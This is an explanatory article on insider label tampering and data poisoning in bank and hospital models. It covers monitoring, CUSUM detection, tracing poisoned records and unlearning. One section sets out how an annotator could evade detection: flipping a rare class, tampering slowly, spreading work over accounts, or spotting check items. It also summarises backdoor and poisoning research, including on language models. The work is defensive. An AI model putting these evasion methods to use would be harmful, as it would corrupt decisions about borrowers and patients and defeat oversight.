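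The agencies also advise buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the supplier's checks. Hashes offer stronger protection for datasets made up of links to web pictures. When a website's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the pictures. In some cases, $60 is enough for an effective attack. If the publisher provides a hash of each original picture, the buyer can discard any download that doesn't match.

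The guidance is less useful against insiders. It tells organisations to protect data from them and to use access controls, but does not itself mention least privilege, separation of duties or second-person approval. It refers readers to a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, which includes least privilege and separation of duties.

In a guide on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025, updated March 2026) and agencies from seven other countries warn that hashes and signatures only verify data against the source, so they can't reveal changes made before publication. The agencies add that comparing a model's results with historical data is useless if those data were poisoned too. They recommend keeping external data on isolated systems until someone has tested the data.

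### Evidence from ordinary fraud

Nobody seems to have measured how often access rules prevent label tampering. The closest large body of data concerns employees who steal from or defraud their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated, and compares organisations that had a particular control with those that didn't.

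| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

Rotation and compulsory holidays put someone else in charge of an employee's records for a while, which may expose a fraud that needs the employee's constant attention. But these figures show only associations. Organisations with support programmes also lost much less, even though such programmes don't check anyone's records, probably in part because these organisations were better run. The durations are more persuasive, since frauds ended no sooner in organisations with support programmes but lasted half as long in those with surprise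 audits. All the figures exclude undiscovered frauds.

The report also shows how often people get around controls. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. The median loss rose from $55,000 for one perpetrator to $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. In 19% of cases, the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. More than half of the tips came from employees, so a bank should give its staff a safe way to report a colleague who alters labels.

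Random assignment combined with unannounced checks has the strongest evidence, though that evidence comes from another field. The evidence for second-person approval is mixed. Least privilege, separation of duties and recusal are based mainly on security custom, supported by the argument that people can't misuse access they don't have. The case for hashes and signatures is mathematical. Laboratory experiments support keeping the reference set out of an attacker's reach.

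### Small organisations and surveillance

These rules are hardest to apply in small organisations. ACFE found that 16% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones. A clinic where two people handle all the data can't fully separate labelling, training and testing. It could ask another clinic or an outside auditor to hold a few hundred verified records, which would take little work and still prevent an insider from altering every copy of the labels.

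Annotators may also object that logging everything they do is surveillance. The objection is stronger against software that watches employees' general behaviour for signs of disloyalty. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines language models used for this purpose, mainly on datasets of simulated employees and scripted incidents. The paper warns against treating such research as an endorsement of workplace monitoring or support for allegations against workers.

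To protect its labels, an organisation needs to record only changes to the data, not emails, breaks or keystrokes, and it can restrict who reads the log. The log can protect an honest clerk, since it shows the reason for each change and who approved it. If a change looks suspicious, a reviewer should compare the label with the original evidence before anyone questions the person who made the change.

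## What must be monitored, and how soon can an attack be noticed?

A clerk who falsifies only the cases they are allowed to edit breaks no access rule, so a bank can catch them only by noticing a change in the labels or in the model's decisions. Unlike a one-off label audit, which examines a dataset as it stands, monitoring compares new data with old and can expose an annotator whose previously good work has deteriorated. The table lists what the bank could monitor.

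| Signal | What a change may reveal | When the bank can see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each label, by annotator, week and group | Labels that lean in one direction | Days to weeks | Flips in both directions that cancel out |
| Edits to old labels | Someone rewriting settled cases | The same day | Labels that were false from the start |
| Answers to secret check items | An annotator who makes more errors than before | Weeks to months | A few well-chosen flips |
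| Error on the reference set | A model that has learned false labels | At each retraining | Groups missing from the reference set |
| Differences between the old model and the new one | Groups that the new model treats differently | At each retraining | False labels that both models learned |
| Gap between the live model and a simple trusted one | Decisions that only the live model would make | At each decision | Errors that both models share |
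| Predictions for staff and contractors | An insider who has made the model favour them | At each retraining | Favours for friends and relatives |
| Share of applicants refused, by group | A group shut out of credit | Days to weeks | Very small groups |
| Actual outcomes | Wrong approvals, whatever the cause | A year or more for defaults | People whom the model refused |

Comparing annotators' label rates works best when software assigns cases at random, because honest annotators should then report similar rates. If 5% of a hospital's scans show disease, a radiologist who has read 2,000 of them should have found about 100, give or take 20. Finding only 60 by chance would be very unlikely. If radiologists choose their own cases, or one of them works mainly with children, the same gap may have an innocent explanation.

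Edits to old labels are easier to interpret, since most settled loans never need correcting. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a software-security non-profit, suggests looking for suspicious changes such as edits outside office hours. An insider can avoid this check by working normal hours, but it is harder to hide which loans were edited. If a bank corrects 2,000 labels a year across 400 towns of similar size, it should see about five per town, so 30 changes from "defaulted" to "repaid" in one town deserve a closer look.

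The bank can compare successive models by running them on the same 10,000 past applicants and listing the groups whose approval rate changed most. It can also compare the live model with a simpler one trained on data from a source the bank trusts. O'Reilly recommends recording any large disagreement between the two, then using the simpler model's prediction or sending the case to a person. However, the simpler model slowly becomes outdated, so disagreements increase even if nobody attacks. Retraining it on the newest labels would solve that problem but could teach it the same false labels as the live model.

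Overall accuracy measures are a poor substitute for these comparisons. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector that researchers trained on three months of files and tested on files from later months. Its AUROC, a ranking score where 1 is perfect, never fell below 0.9986. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and in two later months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. It also caught only 70% to 96% of malware from families it had never seen, compared with 97% to 99% from known families. Nobody attacked this detector, but a bank should still watch the share of applicants it refuses at the cutoff it actually uses, because that share can change while the overall measure stays almost perfect.

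### Checking predictions about staff

The O'Reilly article proposes running the model on the bank's own staff. When the bank does this, it should compare each employee's predicted risk under the old model and the new one. Comparing employees with similar customers would not expose an engineer who relabelled borrowers with a profile like their own, because the new model would favour every customer with that profile.

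Some large changes will be innocent. Suppose an ordinary retraining halves the predicted risk of 1% of people. In a bank with 2,000 employees and contractors, about 20 of them will benefit by chance. The bank should start with those who can edit labels or the queries that produce them. If there are 40 such people, the expected number who benefit by chance is 0.4, and roughly one retraining in three will benefit at least one of them. When one of them does benefit, the bank should check the labels of similar past borrowers against the original evidence. Until it has done that, the change is only weak evidence against the employee.

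O'Reilly also suggests looking for patterns in the model's residuals for staff, such as employees defaulting more often than predicted. This comparison requires real outcomes, and few banks lend to enough of their own staff to learn much from it.

### The cumulative-sum test

Check items are records with verified labels that an organisation mixes into an annotator's ordinary work without saying which ones they are. Suppose 5% of the scans a hospital gives an annotator are check items. The annotator normally gets 2% of labels wrong, then starts flipping another 3% on purpose, which raises the error rate to 5%. The hospital wants to notice the change quickly without accusing honest annotators who have a bad week.

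The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does this with a running total that starts at zero. After each check item, the hospital adds

ln(0.05 / 0.02) = +0.916 if the annotator's label is wrong

ln(0.95 / 0.98) = −0.031 if it is right

and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen limit, here ln 1000, or about 6.91.

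Each amount is the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is from someone with a 5% error rate than from someone with a 2% error rate. About 30 correct answers cancel one mistake, so a single mistake has little effect, but eight mistakes in a row set off the alarm. Without the reset, years of correct answers could offset later mistakes and hide tampering.

Once the tampering starts, the total rises on average by

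0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 = 0.0163

per check item. Statisticians call this the information per item, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two error rates. Dividing the limit by it gives the approximate detection delay: 6.91 / 0.0163 = 424 check items. These come among about 8,500 labels, of which the annotator has altered about 250.

The limit also determines how often the test raises false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of such tests, defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm. Its proof for a closely related test also applies to CUSUM and shows that this limit produces at most one false alarm per 1,000 check items on average.

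That guarantee is very cautious. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse more precise formulas:

average delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D₁

average time between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D₀

Here h is the limit, D₁ is the average rise of 0.0163 during tampering, and D₀ is the average fall of 0.0121 while the annotator is honest, ignoring the resets. The formulas give a delay of about 363 check items and a false alarm about every 82,000 check items. Both figures are slightly too low because the total usually overshoots the limit.

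If the annotator labels 1,000 scans a week, 50 of them are check items, and the alarm comes after seven or eight weeks. An honest annotator would work for more than 30 years on average before causing a false alarm. A company with 100 such annotators would have a false alarm about every four months, which it could easily investigate.

CUSUM is hard to improve on for this task. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that he proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a much shorter worst-case delay. The hospital can still shorten the delay by using more check items. If check items made up 20% of the work, the alarm would come after about 2,100 labels, about 60 of them altered. But the hospital would then be paying for a fifth of its annotators' work without getting new labels from it.

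Even 60 altered labels may be too many. In the earlier example of borrowers just below the bank's 10% limit, flipping three labels was enough to deny credit to the whole group. CUSUM can limit the bulk damage a careless or dishonest annotator does, but a targeted attack may be over before the CUSUM total has moved.

### How an annotator can avoid the alarm

An annotator can confine the flips to one rare class. Suppose 1% of scans show a rare cancer, and the annotator labels all of them "healthy". The overall error rate rises only from 2% to 3%. The total then still falls by an average of 0.0027 per check item, so it reaches the limit only through a chance run of errors. This would take roughly 3,000 check items, or 60,000 labels, and by then about 600 patients with the cancer would have a false label.

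A separate CUSUM for that cancer helps only if enough check items show it. If the annotator flips half of the cancer labels, a test tuned to that error rate needs about six cancer check items to detect the change. When 1% of check items show the cancer, it takes about 12,000 labels for six to appear, and by then the annotator has altered about 60. If the hospital makes a fifth of its check items cancer scans, six appear within about 600 labels, and the annotator has altered about three. However, an annotator who suddenly sees far more cancer than usual may guess that some of the scans are check items.

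Slow tampering also delays the alarm. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the delay is inversely proportional to the information per item, so faint changes take much longer to detect. The table applies the more precise formulas to our annotator. For each rate of tampering, it assumes the hospital has tuned the test to exactly that rate and set the limit to keep false alarms about 82,000 check items apart. A real hospital wouldn't know the rate, so its delays would be longer.

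| Labels flipped on purpose | Check items before the alarm | Total labels by then | Altered labels by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 360 | 7,300 | 220 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 37,000 | 370 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 580,000 | 580 |

The number of altered labels peaks at just over 600, for a tampering rate of about 0.15%, and falls again for still slower attacks. Ramtin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The detection delay for an ordinary attacker grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 140 more check items at this hospital. But an attacker who knows the false-alarm setting can make changes so faint that the delay grows in direct proportion to the time between false alarms, and the alarm then performs little better than chance.

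Flipping labels more slowly delays detection, but it also slows the attack. At 1,000 labels a week, an attacker who flips 0.1% of them would take 11 years to set off the alarm. But an annotator who needs only 30 false labels could insert them at a rate of 0.5% and finish in about six weeks, on average nearly two years before the alarm.

Someone who controls several accounts can do more damage in less time. If one person spreads 8,500 labels over ten accounts, each account answers only about 42 check items, and its total will usually be far below the limit. Closing an account and opening another also resets the total to zero. A company can respond by adding up the results of accounts that share a device, an address or a bank account.

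Check items also fail if annotators can recognise them. An annotator who recognises half of them and answers those honestly has an error rate of 3.5% on check items while still flipping 3% of all other labels. Detection then takes roughly 1,200 check items, more than three times as many. If the annotator recognises all of them, the test cannot detect the flipping. Check items should therefore come from the same scanners as ordinary work, look equally difficult, and never appear twice to the same person. Annotators can still tell each other about check items, so the hospital has to keep replacing the items.

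CUSUM has similar trouble detecting attacks that don't involve annotation. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks on world models, which predict how an AI agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. A CUSUM test on the prediction errors detected aggressive poisoning but became less effective when the attacker kept the poisoned data close to the model's predictions.

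### Telling an attack from drift

Drift is a change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to outcomes, and it happens with or without an attacker. When unemployment rises, for example, people with a given income default more often, and a credit model has to learn this. A bank needs to distinguish drift from attacks, because rejecting all changes would leave its model outdated and accepting them all would let an attacker's data into training.

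*AI Data Security*, guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) with the NSA and other agencies, also suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb may work for a hurried break-in, but it is unreliable for labels, because an insider can alter them gradually and legitimate changes can be sudden. The guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger among the possible causes of drift.

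For labels, a better test is to check them against the original evidence. Drift is a real change in the world, so the new labels are correct even when they differ from the model's predictions, whereas label flipping makes labels wrong without any such change. Suppose the recorded default rate in one town has fallen from 10% to 2% over the last 500 loans. If borrowers really have become more reliable, bank statements will confirm the 490 loans labelled "repaid". If the true rate is still 10%, 40 of those labels are false, and checking 50 of the 490 at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the check does find false labels, the bank still has to find out whether someone falsified them on purpose.

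Comparing labels across clerks and branches can narrow the search before anyone checks documents. A recession affects loans whichever clerk recorded them, while tampering by one clerk affects only the loans that clerk could edit. The comparison won't distinguish tampering from an honest misunderstanding at one branch, but the bank needs to correct the labels in either case.

Real drift can also hide an attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject false records during a genuine change, so that they contradict what the model should be learning. Such records may look like a new trend and use up experts' limited time for labelling. In the town with the surprising default rate, for example, an insider could wait for a real economic recovery before relabelling defaults as repaid.

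Some defences don't try to separate the two causes. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes that hospitals or companies training a model together exclude a participant from any round in which its updates shift significantly. Like the robust aggregation rules, this can shut out an honest hospital whose patients have changed.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead monitors the training loss that each participant reports. In its experiment, all participants had stable losses at first, and spikes appeared once a malicious participant began to manipulate its reports. The method then gave that participant less weight for several rounds. However, this attack was easy to detect because the attacker manipulated the same number that the defence monitored. A hospital that trained on false labels but reported its loss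 accurately might show no spike.

### Models that retrain continually

Continual retraining lets false labels reach the model sooner. Some systems update with every record, and others retrain whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. A drift detector usually tracks the model's error rate or the distribution of its inputs. It was not designed to detect attacks, and recent experiments suggest that it does so poorly.

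In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped labels in network traffic data and counted the alarms from the EDDM detector. The table shows their results for five continuously learning models, run without the defence they also tested.

| Model | Alarms with no labels flipped | With 40% flipped | With 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
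| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Only the last two models had more alarms under attack than on clean data. For the adaptive random forest, flipping 40% of the labels reduced alarms from 13 to 3, so an operator who treated alarms as a sign of attack would have suspected the clean data more than the poisoned data. Other detectors raised fewer alarms than EDDM.

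Nwokoye and colleagues also report that no alarm coincided with a record whose label they had flipped. This result is hard to interpret because, when every training label is false, any alarm raised on the training data must coincide with a flipped label. The alarms presumably came from other data. The alarm counts are better evidence, though the experiment used one dataset and the researchers have not yet repeated the runs.

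A detector that chooses which records to learn from gives attackers another way to poison the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines a system that adds the most unusual new files to its training data. An attacker can submit harmless files that look unusual and contain a trigger. Analysts correctly label them as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. In one of the two datasets, with 100 poisoned files, the classifier mistook at least 87% of malware containing the trigger for harmless files.

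Analysts inspected by hand the 500 most unusual of about 6,200 files in a month, so the attacker also had to keep that malware out of those 500. Here, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some detectors learned to tell the poisoned files apart by spreading them out, which moved files with the trigger away from ordinary harmless ones. In one test, the average distance rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger detector network the distance hardly changed, so a defender can't count on this effect.

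If the system doesn't keep its old data, an attacker may need to control only one batch. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) explains that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. But a supplier who provides one month's data may control every example the model is trained on that month. Poisoned examples could then make up 100% of that month's data, but only a small fraction of the data used over the system's lifetime.

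Comparing each batch with the one before can help. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a model using this check can still converge if the poisoned batches make up an ever smaller share of the total. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who poisons, say, one batch in ten indefinitely.

Operators can also avoid retraining at every alarm. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system called RAR that retrains only if it has enough labels and the model's performance has measurably fallen. It tries each new model on part of the live data before adopting it. Before any real drift had begun, RAR retrained an eighth to a third as often as a system that retrained at every alarm.

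This caution lowered the overall score on most of the data streams with artificially created drift. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, dropping the trial stage improved the score on 11 of 13 streams. RAR also did worse than simple retraining on the stream with deliberately corrupted inputs. The score counts every wrong prediction equally and the corruption did not involve labels, so the results don't show whether a hospital should retrain cautiously. They do show that fewer false alarms can come with slower adaptation to real change.

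### Waiting for outcomes

Sadeghian and colleagues separate signals that need labels from signals that need only features. If labels arrive with a delay of τ, an accuracy check today can use only cases at least τ old, while a feature check can use today's cases. Feature checks can therefore reveal a broken sensor or a change in applicants immediately, but they are the least likely to reveal flipped labels.

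Suppose an insider's false labels make the bank predict a 2% default rate for a group whose true rate is 10%. The bank grants 20 loans a month to this group and learns after 12 months whether each borrower has defaulted. A CUSUM test comparing the two rates adds 0.084 to its score per loan on average, so it needs about 82 completed outcomes to reach an alarm threshold of ln 1000. It raises the alarm about 16 months after the first loan made on the false prediction, because the first outcomes take 12 months to arrive and collecting enough of them takes another four. By then the bank has made about 320 of these loans.

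Checking the results every day instead of every month would hardly help, since most of the delay comes from waiting for defaults. A more sensitive test could save at most four months. The bank could gain more from a faster substitute for defaults, such as missed first payments, which appear within weeks. But many borrowers who miss one payment later catch up, and some who will default pay on time at first, so the bank needs to set a separate normal range for the substitute.

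When a model wrongly refuses good borrowers, the bank never learns that they would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff and track whether they repay, though it would lose some money on bad loans. A doctor can't run a similar test, because it would mean giving randomly chosen patients a dose that the model considers dangerous.

### Checking at retraining and checking live decisions

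A model that the bank retrains once a quarter changes only at retraining. If false labels cause the new version to refuse 60% of a group instead of 30%, the bank can detect this before release by running the old and new versions on past applications. A CUSUM test on live decisions would need about 36 applications from the group to detect the change. If five arrive each week, that takes about seven weeks, during which the bank wrongly refuses applicants. Checks before release are therefore the better protection against poisoned labels, provided that the bank examines the affected group.

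Live monitoring can reveal changes that no test on old data shows. After release, an engineer may alter the software that applies the model, or applicants may start using a trigger that was rare before. O'Reilly describes comparing how often each part of a model is active in training and in live use. In its example, one branch of a decision tree covers 0.1% of the training data but handles 75% of live cases within an hour. This comparison might reveal a flood of loan requests ending in 37, but it would miss a single request from an accomplice.

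The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends continuous monitoring in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, so that operators notice drift before it affects patients. Monitoring label edits and check items can reveal tampering before a model learns from it, but monitoring loan defaults or missed tumours mostly confirms harm that began months earlier. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to detect falsified labels in a working bank or hospital, so these estimates rest on calculations and on experiments with other kinds of data.

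An organisation is more likely to detect poisoned labels before they affect a model if it waits before training on new labels. The annotator who flips 3% of labels sets off the CUSUM alarm after about eight weeks on average. If the hospital retrains every 13 weeks on all its data, such an annotator who starts in the second half of that period will usually have poisoned the next model before the alarm. If the hospital holds each label back for three months, the alarm will usually come first. The model would then learn about new diseases or equipment three months later, which may be acceptable for common conditions but not during an epidemic.

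## How is a system repaired after its data have been altered?

A hospital that receives an alert about one annotator's labels still has to find out which labels are false, when the tampering began and which models were trained on the altered data, all while continuing to treat patients. A sensible order is to secure the evidence, decide what to do with the model, find and correct the altered records, retrain, test, and then review the decisions that the poisoned model influenced.

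### Securing the evidence and suspending the model

Before staff correct false labels, somebody should copy the training table, the log of label changes, the code and every saved model, and record a hash of each copy. If the hospital overwrites these files, nobody can reproduce the bad predictions.

Some tracing methods also need data saved during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a server that stores the shared model and each participant's updates at intervals, so that investigators can later identify who poisoned the model. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that such methods don't extend to code-completion models, because their developers don't keep the gradients, which show how each training record changed the parameters.

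Nobody who could have altered the labels should run the investigation. At ByteDance, the intern's accusers say he took part in the debugging meetings.

The organisation also has to decide quickly whether to keep using the model. Switching off a fraud detector may do more harm than leaving a slightly corrupted one running. A dosing model is easier to suspend, because doctors can go back to standard dosing tables. A bank can send only the affected group's applications to loan officers, but an insider who relabelled one town's applications may also have relabelled another's. If the bank sends every application to loan officers, reviewing 200 a day at 30 minutes each takes 100 hours, or about 13 full-time employees. Loan officers also regain the discretion to do favours.

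### Which earlier version is safe?

The quickest replacement is an earlier version of the model, but it is safe only if its training data predate the tampering. Suppose the hospital released models on 5 January, 6 April and 6 July 2026, each trained on all labels up to that day, and the CUSUM alarm for an annotator went off on 20 July. If the annotator flipped 3% of labels, the average detection delay is about 360 check items, or just over seven weeks at 50 a week. The tampering then probably began around 30 May, which would make the April model the latest one trained without the false labels.

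But the hospital doesn't know the flipping rate. At 1%, even a test tuned to that rate takes about 1,900 check items, or 38 weeks. That delay would put the start of the flipping in late October 2025, before all three models. The CUSUM total is a better guide to the start than the average delay, because the most likely start is just after the total was last zero.

A second radiologist could confirm the date by rereading 400 of the annotator's scans from each month, working backwards. The normal error rate of 2% would produce about 8 mistakes in 400, and flipping a further 3% of the labels would raise that to about 20. Flipping 1% would add only about four, so the hospital would need larger samples to rule it out.

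If someone has edited old records, the date of the edit, rather than the date of the case, determines which models were corrupted. For example, a clerk who changed the label of a 2023 loan in May 2026 corrupted only the models trained after that edit.

A bank that learns of the problem from actual defaults has to go back much further to find a safe version. In the earlier example, the alarm came about 16 months after the first loan made on a false prediction. If the alarm came on 1 December 2026, the poisoned model was already in use around 1 August 2025, and the last safe version is older than that. Drift may have made that version so inaccurate that loan officers would do better.

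### Tracing a bad prediction to training records

Investigators can work backwards from a prediction they know to be wrong. The simplest method is to retrain the model without a suspect record and see whether the prediction improves. In the five-patient example, one altered dose made the model recommend 4 mg for a patient with a size score of 5, who needs 10 mg. Leaving out the altered record brings the recommendation back to 10 mg, while leaving out any other record keeps it at 4 mg or lowers it. The investigator knows the dose this patient really needs, which a defender using TRIM does not.

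Retraining once per record takes too long with large data sets. Influence functions avoid the retraining, but *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) found that they worked poorly on neural networks. When the researchers used them to trace a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, precision (the share of flagged records that really were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records found) were both below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Poisoned records also act together, so if 500 of them cause the same error, removing one changes almost nothing.

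Shan and colleagues therefore test groups of records.

1. The investigator starts with one input that the attack caused the model to get wrong.
2. For each training record, the investigator calculates how the parameters would shift if the model had learned nothing from it, and sorts the records into two clusters by that shift.
3. The investigator trains a copy of the model to give every class equal probability on one cluster while keeping its answers on all other records. This approximates a model that never saw the cluster.
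4. If the copy is at least as confident of the wrong answer as the original was, the cluster is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
5. The investigator divides the remaining records again, and stops when no innocent cluster is left to remove.

The table gives some of the results, each averaged over 1,000 wrong predictions.

| Attack | Training records | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
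| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 99.1% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Altered pictures with correct labels, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Backdoor, malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, the tracing method missed about 55 of the roughly 5,000 poisoned pictures and flagged about 25 clean ones. Precision matters because a flagged record can lead to an accusation against whoever supplied it. Attempts to evade the tracing lowered precision and recall by less than 4%.

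These results may not carry over to banks and hospitals. None of the attacks changed only labels. The federated-learning paper also found that the method performs worse when the training data are unbalanced, as they are when 5% of borrowers default. A bank also seldom knows that a particular prediction was wrong, since a borrower with a true default risk of 2% can still default.

Influence functions have improved since 2021. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that transforms a misclassified image and flags training records whose influence on it then drops sharply. Clean records don't show this drop consistently. In tests of three attacks on image models, retraining without the flagged records removed the poison.

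Tracing is also becoming practical for language models. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that push a model's parameters in the same direction as its harmful answers. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors, mainly by limiting the calculation to the last four blocks of the network. They then tested the method on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, checking whether it ranked 6,000 insecure examples above 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUROC was 0.865 for one model but 0.604 for the other, which is not much better than guessing, so an investigator wouldn't know how well the method would work on a new model.

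### Restoring labels instead of deleting records

Deleting the records with false labels doesn't repair the model, because the hidden defaults are still missing from the data. In the town where an insider hid 80 of the 100 defaults among 1,000 loans, the recorded default rate fell from 10% to 2%. If the bank deletes those 80 records, 20 defaults remain among 920 loans, and the rate is still only 2.2%. Restoring the true labels brings it back to 10%.

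Deleting the altered records works better when the attacker has added false defaults. In a group of 200 borrowers with 10 real defaults, marking 11 repaid loans as defaults raises the recorded rate from 5% to 10.5%. Deleting those 11 records lowers it to 5.3%.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to trace who altered the data. Retraining without a guilty clerk's records would hardly change the prediction for the town, so the clerk would look innocent. A bank with a complete log of edits can instead undo one clerk's edits at a time, retrain after each and see whose edits moved the prediction. It should then check those edits against bank statements, because an honest clerk may have corrected real mistakes. A simple credit model trains quickly enough to make this practical for dozens of clerks.

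### Machine unlearning or full retraining?

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to try to remove the effect of chosen records without retraining from scratch. The goal is usually to match a model trained without those records. Even perfect unlearning would therefore help the town no more than deleting the 80 records and retraining.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image network (ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10) and a language model (GPT-2, with film reviews). Each method could use a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training computation. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures had reduced the image network's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining, but some other methods reduced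 it to the level of random guessing. No method fully removed the targeted attacks from either model.

This may be because poisoned records move the parameters further than ordinary records do, and in directions that further training on clean data barely reverses, as happened in experiments on simpler models. The image attacks altered pictures, not labels, but *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on the same type of network after 2,500 and 5,000 label flips, and success again varied widely. One method kept the model accurate after unlearning 2,500 flips but not 5,000.

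Full retraining needs a nearly complete list of the altered records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered 1% of the training data and found that retraining failed to remove the damage even when they had identified and deleted 80% of the altered records, because the remaining 20% taught the new model the same fault. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also warns that retraining is not the gold standard in this situation.

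One unlearning method, SSD, dampens the parameters that matter most to the known poisoned records. Goel and colleagues found that it removed a backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned pictures, but it lowered general accuracy. It failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined SSD and, for backdoors, cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

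A method called REM works against a wider range of attacks. It adds spare neurons to the network, removes the effect of the known false records from the original neurons, and then trains on all the data while steering whatever resembles those records into the spare neurons. Finally, it deletes the spare neurons. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 altered records, of which the defender had found between 10% and 100%. The table shows averages over random label swaps, swaps between two classes, and a backdoor.

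| Repair | Altered pictures now classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Full retraining without the known false records | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Retraining does badly here mainly because the averages include cases where most of the altered records were still in the data. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for networks that learn from linked records. Its method needed only 5% of the altered records and did better than retraining without them.

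Sometimes the training data no longer exist or belong to a supplier. For this case Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose making the fault worse on purpose. The developer prepares a small new data set with the suspected kind of corruption, trains a copy of the model on it, and calculates

repaired parameters = current parameters − α × (copy's parameters − current parameters)

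where α sets the strength of the correction. This nearly eliminated backdoors in a pre-trained image model. It recovered about 69% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels in that model, but only about 35% in networks trained from scratch. On a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, it raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, while further training on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures raised it by 5.2. A hospital with verified labels may therefore do better to train on some of them, as long as it keeps others back for testing.

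Retraining a credit score or a dosing formula takes so little computing that unlearning has little benefit, and the effort should go into finding and correcting the labels. Unlearning is more useful for large networks, especially as a stopgap while the search continues. In either case, the hospital should test the repaired model on its reference set, group by group, and try any trigger the investigators have found. All the unlearning experiments described here used images, text or linked records, so they are weak evidence of how well unlearning works on tables of loans or patients.

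### Decisions already made

The repaired model can help find people the poisoned one misjudged. A bank can run it on every application since the poisoned version went live and list those where the decision changes. In the earlier example, the poisoned model refused 60% of a group instead of 30% for seven weeks, or about 21 of 35 applicants. The bank should find about ten whom it would otherwise have accepted. A loan officer should review them and offer a new decision. The bank usually can't take back a loan it wrongly approved, but it can watch for early arrears. A hospital should have radiologists reread scans that the poisoned model classified as healthy, starting with the patients for whom delay is most dangerous.

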